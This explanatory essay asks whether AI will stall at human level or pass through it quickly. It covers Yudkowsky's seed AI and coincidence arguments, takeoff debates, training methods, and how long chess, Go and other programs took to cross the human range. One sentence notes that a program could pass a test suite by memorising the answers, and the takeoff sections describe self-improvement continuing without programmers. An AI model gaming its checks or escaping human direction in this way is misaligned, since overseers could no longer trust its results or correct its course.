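# Human-level AI: a brief waypoint or a lasting plateau

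## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that does intellectual work about as well as people do. Researchers have long disagreed about what happens after AI reaches that level. On the waypoint view, AI passes through the range of human ability quickly. On the plateau view, it stays within that range, or just above it, for a long time. Neither view includes a date for when AI will reach human level.

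The waypoint view is the older of the two. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge summarized the idea in his essay for *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly."

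The case for a plateau grew out of how developers build current systems, which learn first from what people have written. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. The question is still open among people who build these systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) whether progress will soon level off near human intelligence or the rise of superintelligence has begun.

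### The human range and the Elo scale

The human range in a task is the span of ability from a beginner to the best living human. Both ends are easy to find in some games. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts gives chess ratings of about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for the world champion. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner, through the amateur dan ranks, to ninth professional dan.

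The chess figures are Elo ratings. The Elo scale turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast of their results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A in one game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, about three points from four games, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Across the 2,000 points between beginner and champion, the beginner can expect one point in 100,000 games. After each game a player's rating moves by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ the expected one and $K$ a fixed step size. With $K = 20$, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains about 15 points, and loses only about 5 if the game goes the other way.

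Elo has no maximum, which makes it unusually useful for judging whether progress stops. A program that beats every human can still gain points by beating other programs. On an exam with a top mark of 100, once the best people and the best machines both score 98, the cap keeps the machines' scores nearly flat even if they continue to improve.

Most intellectual work has no rating system, so researchers rank machines against groups of people. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces in a table. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The top levels are hard to tell apart in practice. The table lists the Go program AlphaGo as a virtuoso, whereas *Shaping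 AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman on the same scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* instead divides the range by kind of person: average human, skilled generalist, domain expert and top performer.

"Human level" can therefore mean very different levels of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, who is far less capable than the best living person at most specialist tasks. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system more capable than large organizations of humans. A machine could remain between those two levels for years, and one observer would say it had long passed human level while another would say it had stalled there.

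People also disagree about how wide the human range is. AI Impacts distinguishes width in performance, such as rating points, from width in development effort, meaning how much harder it is to build a machine at the top of the range than one at the bottom. A familiar argument for a quick crossing, which Grace (2015) rejects in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, conflates the two. It holds that the brains of the least and most able people are almost identical in design, so the design work that separates them must be small, and AI should cross the gap "in a blink", as Grace puts it.

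Katja Grace replies with an analogy to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some are very fast and others can barely crawl. A crawling rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair, because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car. A home-built car that has just reached the same speed may need two more centuries of engineering. Similarly, a less able person may have a damaged copy of a very good design, while a machine that performs equally badly may lack such a design. Her reply removes one reason to expect a fast crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one.

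### Three questions that need separate answers

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) divides the history of computer Go into three periods: from the first program to beginner level, from beginner to superhuman level, and the years of improvement after that. The length of the second period is the crossing time. Whether a crossing time counts as short depends on the forecast being tested. In slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, in which the change to superhuman intelligence takes years, with a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours. A five-year crossing would refute a forecast of hours but would still be short compared with a human career.

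The speed at which AI moves through the human range doesn't show whether progress will stop there. One program might take decades to go from beginner to champion and then keep improving at the same pace, while another might reach the level of a good professional in a month and stay there. Genewein and colleagues point out that runaway growth in finite systems usually meets friction and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. The steep part of the curve looks much the same wherever growth will later level off. People who hold the waypoint view expect this to happen far above the best human, while those who hold the plateau view expect it within the human range or just above it.

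*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes what an observer would see in three cases, which differ in how much ability a machine gains by applying its existing ability to self-improvement.

- In an "intelligence fizzle" the returns shrink quickly. Engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only a little more than one, and human workers remain cheaper for most skilled jobs.
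- In an "intelligence combustion" machines take over a growing share of mental work, the world economy speeds up by degrees, and no single machine contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- In an "intelligence explosion" one system improves its own software and hardware so fast that it leaves everybody else behind.

The fizzle is a plateau in economic terms, even though its machine matches one of the most capable people of the twentieth century. Combustion fits the waypoint view because machines can pass the best humans without a sudden jump, so someone can doubt the explosion and still think AI will surpass human level.

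The answer may also differ by task, so testing the waypoint view on one task would not settle it for others. AI might go far beyond people at games and proofs but stay close to them at judging a business plan. This difference would matter a great deal to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes it as almost the default story that superintelligence in every domain arrives soon after AI research is automated. He disputes this inference because he thinks automating research and development is not enough.

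### How a model learns

A modern AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which turn an input into probabilities for the possible outputs. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure. Training methods differ in where that measure comes from.

Imitation learning scores a model by how closely it agrees with people. Language models are first trained on a form of it, next-word prediction. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "She put the kettle on to make some tea." The model receives everything except the last word and assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 0.4 to "tea" and 0.3 to "coffee". Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the writer used, here $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability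 of "tea". Over many sentences, the lowest average penalty goes to a model whose probabilities match how often people continue in each way. If three writers in ten get a fact wrong, the ideal prediction gives the wrong version a probability of 0.3. A chess model can learn the same way, with the position on the board as the input and the move a human played as the missing word.

A model that produces probabilities needs a rule for picking one output, and the usual rule has a setting called the sampling temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. If a chess model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the temperature changes them as follows.

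| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

At temperature 1, a good imitator makes human mistakes about as often as humans do. At a temperature close to zero, it plays the most probable move nearly every time, which removes both the occasional blunder and the occasional brilliant move that few people would find.

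In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive. Suppose it writes ten attempts at 17 × 24 without being shown a worked solution. The three that end in the correct answer, 408, score 1, and the other seven score 0. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failures less probable. Any method that ends in 408 scores 1, even if it appears in no textbook. But if all ten attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from, which is one reason developers often begin with imitation and switch to reinforcement learning once the model succeeds some of the time.

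Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a program plays games against itself. In noughts and crosses, it might start by playing random moves for both sides. Eventually one side completes a row by accident, and training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. In later games the opponent blocks rows more often, so winning takes a better plan, such as threatening two rows at once. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the player, and training requires no human games. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way from the rules alone. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, chess, poker and Stratego among the other games where researchers have used self-play.

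Any such scheme needs a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is right, to assign the scores. In chess, a short program that recognizes checkmate is enough. For software, the verifier may be a test suite, which might give a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and pass it if it returns 1, 2, 3. For mathematics, it may be a proof checker, which accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the ones before. A verifier can be far less capable than the system it checks. Recognizing checkmate, for example, takes much less skill than forcing it. But a verifier checks only what its makers wrote into it, so a program that had memorized the answers to the sorting tests would pass them without being able to sort.

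### Where the training signal comes from

These mechanics bear on the two views because the two training methods favor different behavior. Imitation learning scores a model on how closely it matches people, so a move better than any human would play counts as a wrong prediction. This leads to the claim of an imitation ceiling, which says that a model trained this way cannot do better than the people it imitates. The claim is not obvious, since a model that learns from thousands of people need not copy any one of them, and researchers have examined it by both proof and experiment. Reinforcement learning with a verifier gives the better move more reward because it wins more games, whether or not any human has ever thought of it.

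Developers also use reinforcement learning with scores from human judges, who read two answers and pick the one they prefer. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They would instead use what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences. These can still come from humans. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is measuring a result, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it has to predict how the cake will turn out. Silver and Sutton assert the ceiling on human judgments without measuring it, so the claim needs testing.

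Many systems learn from more than one source, which complicates the test. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated a large collection of human games and then improved by self-play, because the game was too complex for it to learn from scratch, according to *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. Comparing such a program before and after the switch to self-play can show what imitation alone achieved, which its final strength cannot. If imitation sets the limit, systems should stay near the level of the people they learn from when people supply the signal, and surpass it when a verifier does. If systems surpass the best humans just as readily without a verifier, or stall at the same level with one, something other than the source of the signal must explain the results.

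## The seed AI prediction, 1998 to 2002

### More's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In 1998 the philosopher Max More wrote that he had no doubt AI would reach human level, but that an immediate jump from there to drastically greater intelligence seemed doubtful. He was responding to Vinge, who had argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. More granted that engineers could easily speed up a human-level machine, but argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments to finish and need the cooperation of slower people. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. He saw no reason why machines of equal ability should do better, and thought enormous improvements might take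 years, decades or even centuries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He later co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that planned to build a self-improving AI. His reply describes the progress of such an AI using three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing power available to the AI, and efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence in turn affects efficiency, because a smarter program can rewrite its own code better. If each gain in intelligence makes possible only a tiny gain in efficiency, the process stalls at a bottleneck. Beyond what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point, each gain leads to another large enough to sustain the process.

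Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be architecture, the overall organization of the program. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb but could not program new subject areas for itself. An AI that can only tune its existing parts will run out of things to tune, but one that understands its own architecture can design new abilities. He therefore predicted "a sharp snap upwards" once the AI got past this bottleneck. Its intelligence would rise rapidly from below human level to above it, and stop rising only when the AI was intelligent enough to build advanced technology very quickly.

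Yudkowsky argued that a machine with every human ability would already be well above human level, because it would also have a computer's abilities. His example was a chess player that combined Garry Kasparov, the world champion, with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him. This player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, have the results of examining a million moves.

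Yudkowsky conceded twice that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that level might mark a bottleneck for every mind. Someone guessing where AIs will halt, he wrote, "could do worse" than to name the place where all other thinking beings are. He answered that genes and brain development, rather than human intelligence, wire the human brain. The human level therefore shows at most where that process got stuck, and is poor evidence about a program that rewrites itself.

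The second concession concerned hardware. If human programmers turn out to be more efficient designers than the process that wires the brain, they might build an AI of human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power, using all the hardware they have. If that AI is no better at programming than its makers, it has neither spare computing power nor a way to make itself more efficient. Its intelligence could then stay at the human level for years, through two or three further doublings of computing power, though Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit.

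He gave no derivation of that limit. At 18 months per doubling, the rate he used in 2002, two or three doublings take three to four and a half years, and power grows about a hundredfold in ten years. His 1998 reply therefore allowed for a decade at human level, although he didn't expect one. A decade is far longer than the 100 hours or less in Vinge's description of a hard takeoff.

When Yudkowsky posted extracts to the Extropians mailing list as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what such conclusions could be based on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. Hanson drew three lessons from human history. People try the easy, valuable improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later. The world economy improves together, rather than any single creature improving itself. Growth comes mainly from many small improvements, because large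 and easy ones are very rare.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that nature contains no examples of a mind that rewrites itself. Evolution is separate from the humans it improves, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. Each gain would either lead to further gains or fail to, so he expected long stalls and sudden jumps, with little steady progress between them. Unlike Hanson, he saw breakthroughs and bottlenecks in both human evolution and the history of AI. When asked for his evidence, he said in effect that he had designed the seed AI and this was how he thought it would work. That is a reason to read his forecast as a description of one design. It is weak evidence about AI in general, and Hanson's point that easy improvements come first applies to a program's code as much as to an economy.

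Others on the list were less sure than Yudkowsky that a singularity would happen. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued for two weeks over how fast change would come. Near the end, Vinge ranked the possibilities in the order he would bet on them. He put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second, because programmers would never learn to manage the software's complexity.

### The design

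Yudkowsky (1998) also credited More's challenge with prompting *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the first long description of the machine. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he defined a seed AI as one that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to do so again, until it exceeds human ability. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts, because he feared that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual atoms, would produce weapons able to destroy humanity, and he wanted a seed AI to exist first.

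Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fullest account of the design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He saw a mind as a large system of specialized, interdependent parts, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He rejected the search for a single simple principle behind intelligence. Programmers would write a primitive version of the whole system, and any intelligence it showed, however slight, would then help to improve the parts.

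He divided the development of such an AI into stages he called epochs. Three of his sequences have four epochs each, and an AI may move through the sequences at different rates. The starting point is an optimizing compiler, an ordinary tool that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does.

| Epoch | Understanding of its own code | Self-improvement | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
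| First | Rewrites code without changing the underlying method | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Programmers, with no more help than a compiler gives |
| Second | Changes methods to suit simple ideas of what the code is for | Finds a little more if given vastly more computing power | Programmers, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
| Third | Links methods to measures of their usefulness, so it can invent and test new ones | Always has small improvements in view, but only programmers open up new kinds | Programmers supply nearly all the creativity, while the AI does a significant share of the work |
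| Fourth | Understands how the parts produce intelligence and can add new ones | Sometimes makes itself smarter, which opens up new kinds of improvement | Both make the same kind of improvement, but programmers are better at it or have more time |

A fourth sequence ranks overall intelligence. A tool-level AI does what its programmers directly specify, or learns in one subject by a method they chose. A prehuman AI has some sort of working mind, but its abilities don't amount to a significant part of human intelligence. An infrahuman AI has the same basic character as a human mind but is much weaker, though it may excel in a few areas. Yudkowsky suggested testing for this level by asking whether people who talk to the AI recognize it as a mind.

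Yudkowsky deliberately ended the sequences there. He wrote that most AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, and he kept his description of the stages separate from the bolder claim that AI would pass through them. The missing epochs are easy to infer. The AI's contribution to its own development equals the programmers', then exceeds it, and eventually progress continues without the programmers.

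Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a built-in sense for code, which would let it perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive the shape of a chair. Humans have a large part of the brain devoted to vision but nothing comparable for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. An AI with such a sense might beat humans at programming long before it matched them in general. Since programming is the most important skill for self-improvement, the AI could take over its own development while still well below human level in other areas.

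Yudkowsky also distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In the weak kind, something that stays the same works on a body of material whose parts build on each other, as human brains do with culture. New knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture has grown faster and faster, but the brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years. In the strong kind, improvements to the material also improve whatever is doing the improving, as if each new book made its readers' brains larger. He thought no known natural process was of the strong kind. Even so, he thought a seed AI might at first grow more slowly than culture, which grows roughly exponentially, while the AI's intelligence is very weak and programmers do nearly all the work. Later it might grow faster.

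A mailing-list message from the previous year gives the intended order of work. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, listed three stages:

1. The programmers build general intelligence, while the AI modifies itself only in unintelligent ways.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to modify itself, and comes to understand its own design well enough to rewrite itself in machine code.
3. The AI's skills, above all its design skills, rise to human level, or it acquires more hardware, until it goes beyond human intelligence.

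In the same message, Yudkowsky defines a hard takeoff as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't halt until the AI far exceeds human intelligence. Unlike Vinge's definition, his sets no time limit, so a takeoff lasting several years could still count as hard. He thought a hard takeoff would probably begin once the AI had human-style intelligence, but significantly before that intelligence equaled a human's. If so, the AI would pass through the human range during the takeoff, and people would have little time to work with a human-level machine.

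The early milestones show how far the project was from that point. One was for the AI to form the concept "three billiard balls" by itself, after the programmers had deleted the version they wrote by hand. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn to play noughts and crosses at about the same stage, or somewhat earlier.

### The coincidence argument

Near the end of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky gives a four-step argument that AI would not stay at human level even if nobody knew how fast it could improve.

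1. Human intelligence is the first level able to ask the question. People find themselves at this level because their species was the first to become capable of rapid cultural growth and of studying its own evolution. They would find themselves here whether or not minds could go much further.
2. For an AI to reach human level and then stay there for a long time, something would have to block every route to further improvement at that one level. Yudkowsky borrows an image from Go, in which a player captures stones by filling every empty point next to them.
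3. Nothing in the first step suggests that such limits lie at the human level, so it would be too much of a coincidence if all of them did.
4. Human-equivalent AI is therefore not a durable state. An AI could remain below human level indefinitely, or far above it, but it would only pass through the level itself.

He also gives a second argument for the third step. Even if human evolution had stalled for a very long time, he argues, that would show a limit on evolution working with neurons, whereas programmers use different methods and work with transistors. Evolution can't make two changes at once if each is harmful without the other, but programmers routinely plan such changes. His example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Assigning a spare word to a new amino acid could make new proteins possible, but in any complex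 organism it would also garble existing ones unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

The argument rests on few assumptions. It gives no date for human-level AI and could hold even if building it is extremely hard. It doesn't require self-improvement, because human engineers could also take the routes past human level. This makes it a better answer to whether AI stops at human level than to how quickly it passes that level.

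More had asked why human-level machines should manage what human scientists had not. Yudkowsky replied that if humans can build a human-equivalent AI, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to deny that this AI could learn to improve its own code, a problem humans would by then have solved. This answers More only in part. The AI would have the skill its makers used to bring it to human level, but the next improvement might be harder, as it is in the ten-year stall Yudkowsky had described in 1998.

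### How far one improvement could go

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes to explain why it might be fast. The effect of an improvement includes the further improvements it triggers, the ones those trigger, and so on. The arrangement of the dominoes matters more than how hard the first one falls.

Simple arithmetic makes the comparison precise. Suppose that each improvement triggers $k$ more of the same size on average. One improvement by the programmers leads to $k$ improvements in the next round, $k^2$ in the round after that, and so on. For $k$ below 1 the total, including the first, is

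$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The AI's own work doubles the effect of whatever the programmers do when $k = 0.5$, and multiplies it by ten when $k = 0.9$. When $k$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

| $k$ | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

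*The table counts the programmers' original improvement as the first round.*

In these terms, the Transcend Point of 1998 is the point where $k$ reaches 1. A small difference in $k$ near that point determines whether the process ends. It ends at 0.9 and continues at 1.1, but an observer who watched only the first few rounds would have trouble telling the two apart.

Yudkowsky gives no estimate of $k$. He writes that nobody knows where open-ended self-improvement begins, or how fast progress would be after that. There is also no reason for $k$ to stay constant. Hanson argued, in effect, that it falls as the AI uses up the easy improvements, and Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that it rises as the AI gets smarter. Neither had a measurement. Measuring $k$ requires AI systems that do AI research, which existed by 2026. Later forecasters replaced $k$ with a returns parameter, which compares growth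 in the efficiency of AI software with growth in research effort.

The sum also leaves out how long each round takes. With the same $k$ of 1.1, 50 rounds take less than two months if each takes a day, but more than twelve years if each requires a three-month experiment. More's remark about waiting for experiments therefore still holds even if Yudkowsky is right that the process never dies out.

A value below 1 doesn't imply a plateau either. If programmers make ten improvements a year and $k$ is 0.9, the AI eventually gains the equivalent of a hundred a year, and it keeps gaining as long as the programmers keep working. The AI would stay at human level only if something stopped both the programmers' improvements and its own. The domino argument is therefore mainly about how fast AI would pass human level, and the case against a stop still rests on the claim that stopping there would be a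 coincidence.

### The hidden premise

The coincidence argument assumes that an AI gets its ability from a source unrelated to how able humans are. Exam marks show why this matters. Two students who have never met might both score 73 by coincidence, but if one copied the other's answers, we would expect their marks to match.

Suppose an AI's progress is equally likely to stop at any of 100 levels, and three of those levels are in the human range. The chance that it stops in the human range is then 3 percent, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by too much coincidence. This figure assumes that all levels are equally likely stopping points and that the human range covers only three of them, and either assumption could be wrong.

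The prediction depends partly on the human range being narrow. Yudkowsky describes the differences between people as a surface froth on the far greater complexity that all humans share. That may be correct for genes, but as Grace argued with her rocket car analogy, the similarity of human brains doesn't show that a machine needs little extra design work to get from the bottom of the range to the top. If the human range covers 30 of the 100 levels, progress has a 30 percent chance of stopping inside it, which wouldn't be very surprising.

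The more important assumption is that all 100 levels are equally likely. This was reasonable for the program Yudkowsky had in mind, because nothing in the method aimed at the human level. Programmers would write the AI's parts by hand, the AI would then rewrite them, and no one would grade it on how closely it resembled a person. Human ability still mattered in one way, because the programmers had to be good enough to get the AI started, and Yudkowsky had conceded in 1998 that it might get stuck at their level of programming skill.

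Imitation learning does aim at human level, because a language model is trained to predict what people wrote. Such a model meets both of Yudkowsky's conditions, since it runs on transistors and wasn't designed the way evolution designs brains. But its training data come from humans, so it lacks the independence that those conditions were supposed to guarantee. If it levels off near the ability of the people it learned from, its training data would explain the match, so a plateau there would not require a coincidence.

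This removes a reason to expect AI to pass the human level, but it doesn't prove that AI will stop there. A model trained on many people might combine their knowledge, and Yudkowsky himself later argued that predicting human text can demand more ability than writing it. Developers can also train a model on the results of its own attempts, as in self-play. Success then no longer depends on matching the people the model first imitated, so the coincidence argument regains much of its strength.

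### What survives of the prediction

Several of the advantages Yudkowsky listed come from running on a computer, so they apply to an AI trained on human text as much as to one programmed by hand. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas chips in 2002 already executed billions of sequential steps a second. If a model did a researcher's work at the same quality and 50 times the speed, it would finish a year's work in about a week.

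An AI could also improve by running on more hardware. By the paper's estimates, prefrontal brain capacity grew about sixfold over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows by that factor in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might not have to wait, since new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much computing power at once. A trained program can also be copied in full as soon as there is a machine to run it on, whereas people need years to pass on a skill.

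These advantages make it unlikely that human-level AI would have only a human-sized effect, but they don't establish that it would have better ideas. Vinge called this kind of progress weak superhumanity. More had already allowed for it, and had repeated Vinge's observation that a dog still couldn't play chess however fast it thought. Yudkowsky made a similar point about numbers when he wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A million fast copies of an average engineer could still do no better than humans on any problem that needs an exceptional engineer.

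The prediction about uneven ability also still holds. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect an AI's strengths and weaknesses to be balanced like a person's, and he called human equivalence a chimera partly for that reason. A machine might be far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at judging character, so its average ability could stay at the human level for years without the machine being equivalent to any human. Someone tracking only the average would see a plateau, even as individual skills passed the human level at different times.

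Nobody has tested the central forecast, because nobody has built a seed AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky intended to start building one as soon as the Singularity Institute found the money. The AI Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry on seed AI lists no known examples. AI instead developed by a route Yudkowsky had argued against. In his 1999 plan, he denied that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, but language models acquired their broad abilities largely from one simple training rule, applied with enormous computing power to human-written text.

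The term "recursive self-improvement" outlasted the seed AI design, in which a single program would rewrite itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes the term from Yudkowsky's 2001 work but widens it to include cases in which humans still do almost all of the research. Under this definition, a company whose engineers use one model to help build the next already qualifies, even if the model speeds them up only slightly.

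## Chess and Go programs that passed the best humans

### How long the crossings took

Games provide the longest record of machines progressing through the range of human ability. None of the programs was a seed AI, since people wrote each better version and built the faster computers that ran it. The record is therefore weak evidence about self-improvement, but much better evidence about whether machines stop improving once they match the best human.

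Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best humans, by the dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957, the first complete chess program, the Bernstein program, played at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest human rating at that point was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and the human record in 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

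The better-known date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. AI Impacts doesn't use it, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating. Using it would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The starting date is less certain. It comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Ratings also depend on who plays whom, and people and programs mostly played in separate pools, so a machine's lead of 20 or 50 points over the best human means little.

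AI Impacts found that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of human beginners to that of the best players. The first Go program dates from 1968, programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, and DeepMind's AlphaGo reached the top in 2017. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so estimates of their level in the 1980s rest on informed guesses, some of them by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. The end date is also partly inferred, because AlphaGo played only three games when it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. A newer version later won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. If the older version would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one would win more than half.

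Programs crossed the human range fastest in image recognition, where it took them three years. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and programs in its annual contest got five guesses at the category of each picture. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training and got between 74 and 89 percent of the pictures right, with a median of 81 percent. A program passed that median in 2012 with 84.7 percent. In 2015 another reached 95.5 percent, slightly above the 94.9 percent scored by a person who had learned many of the categories and practiced on a few hundred images. The three years are therefore the time between passing the median of five untrained volunteers and passing one trained person. Hardly anybody practices this task, so the best possible human score may be higher.

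Two other games fit the slower pattern. AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in English draughts, or checkers, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. The crossing ended in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. In the video game StarCraft, the crossing took about 21 years, though only to the level of a strong professional, according to Korzekwa (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*.

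| Task | Beginner level | Top or trained human level | Crossing time | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | Best program's rating rose to 3558 by July 2020 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | A stronger version appeared within months |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | Researchers found perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (professional) | about 21 years | Programs still improving in 2020 |
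| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Accuracy still rising in 2020, but more slowly |

Chess and Go programs took several decades to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. This is evidence against the argument, which Grace rejected, that AI will pass through the human range quickly because human brains are so alike.

The same record is evidence against a plateau. The best chess program gained an average of 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when it was already better than any human. The early figure depends on Moravec's chart, but even if it is far off, there is no sign of a slowdown at the level of the world champion. Draughts programs did reach a limit, but it came from the game. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and no program can improve on perfect play.

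The chess programs of this period also contained a great deal of human knowledge. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), grandmasters helped choose the features a program used to evaluate a position, and programmers tuned the weight of each one. The program then applied this evaluation to a huge tree of possible continuations. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, examined about 70 million positions a second. It could evaluate any single position less accurately than a grandmaster and still win, because it evaluated so many more positions. Relying on human knowledge therefore does not limit a program to human strength if the program can also calculate ahead.

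### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

The first versions of AlphaGo also began with human knowledge, in the form of recorded games. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind published a version called AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone, without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned.

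Its neural network takes a Go position, encoded as 17 grids of 19 × 19 ones and zeros, and produces two outputs. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move on the current board and the seven before it, eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last marks whose turn it is. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, $v$, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move.

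The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each search consists of 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position $s$ and follows, at each step, the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

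Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large when $P$ is high and $N$ is low, and it shrinks each time a simulation tries the move. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes that value in the averages of all the moves that led there.

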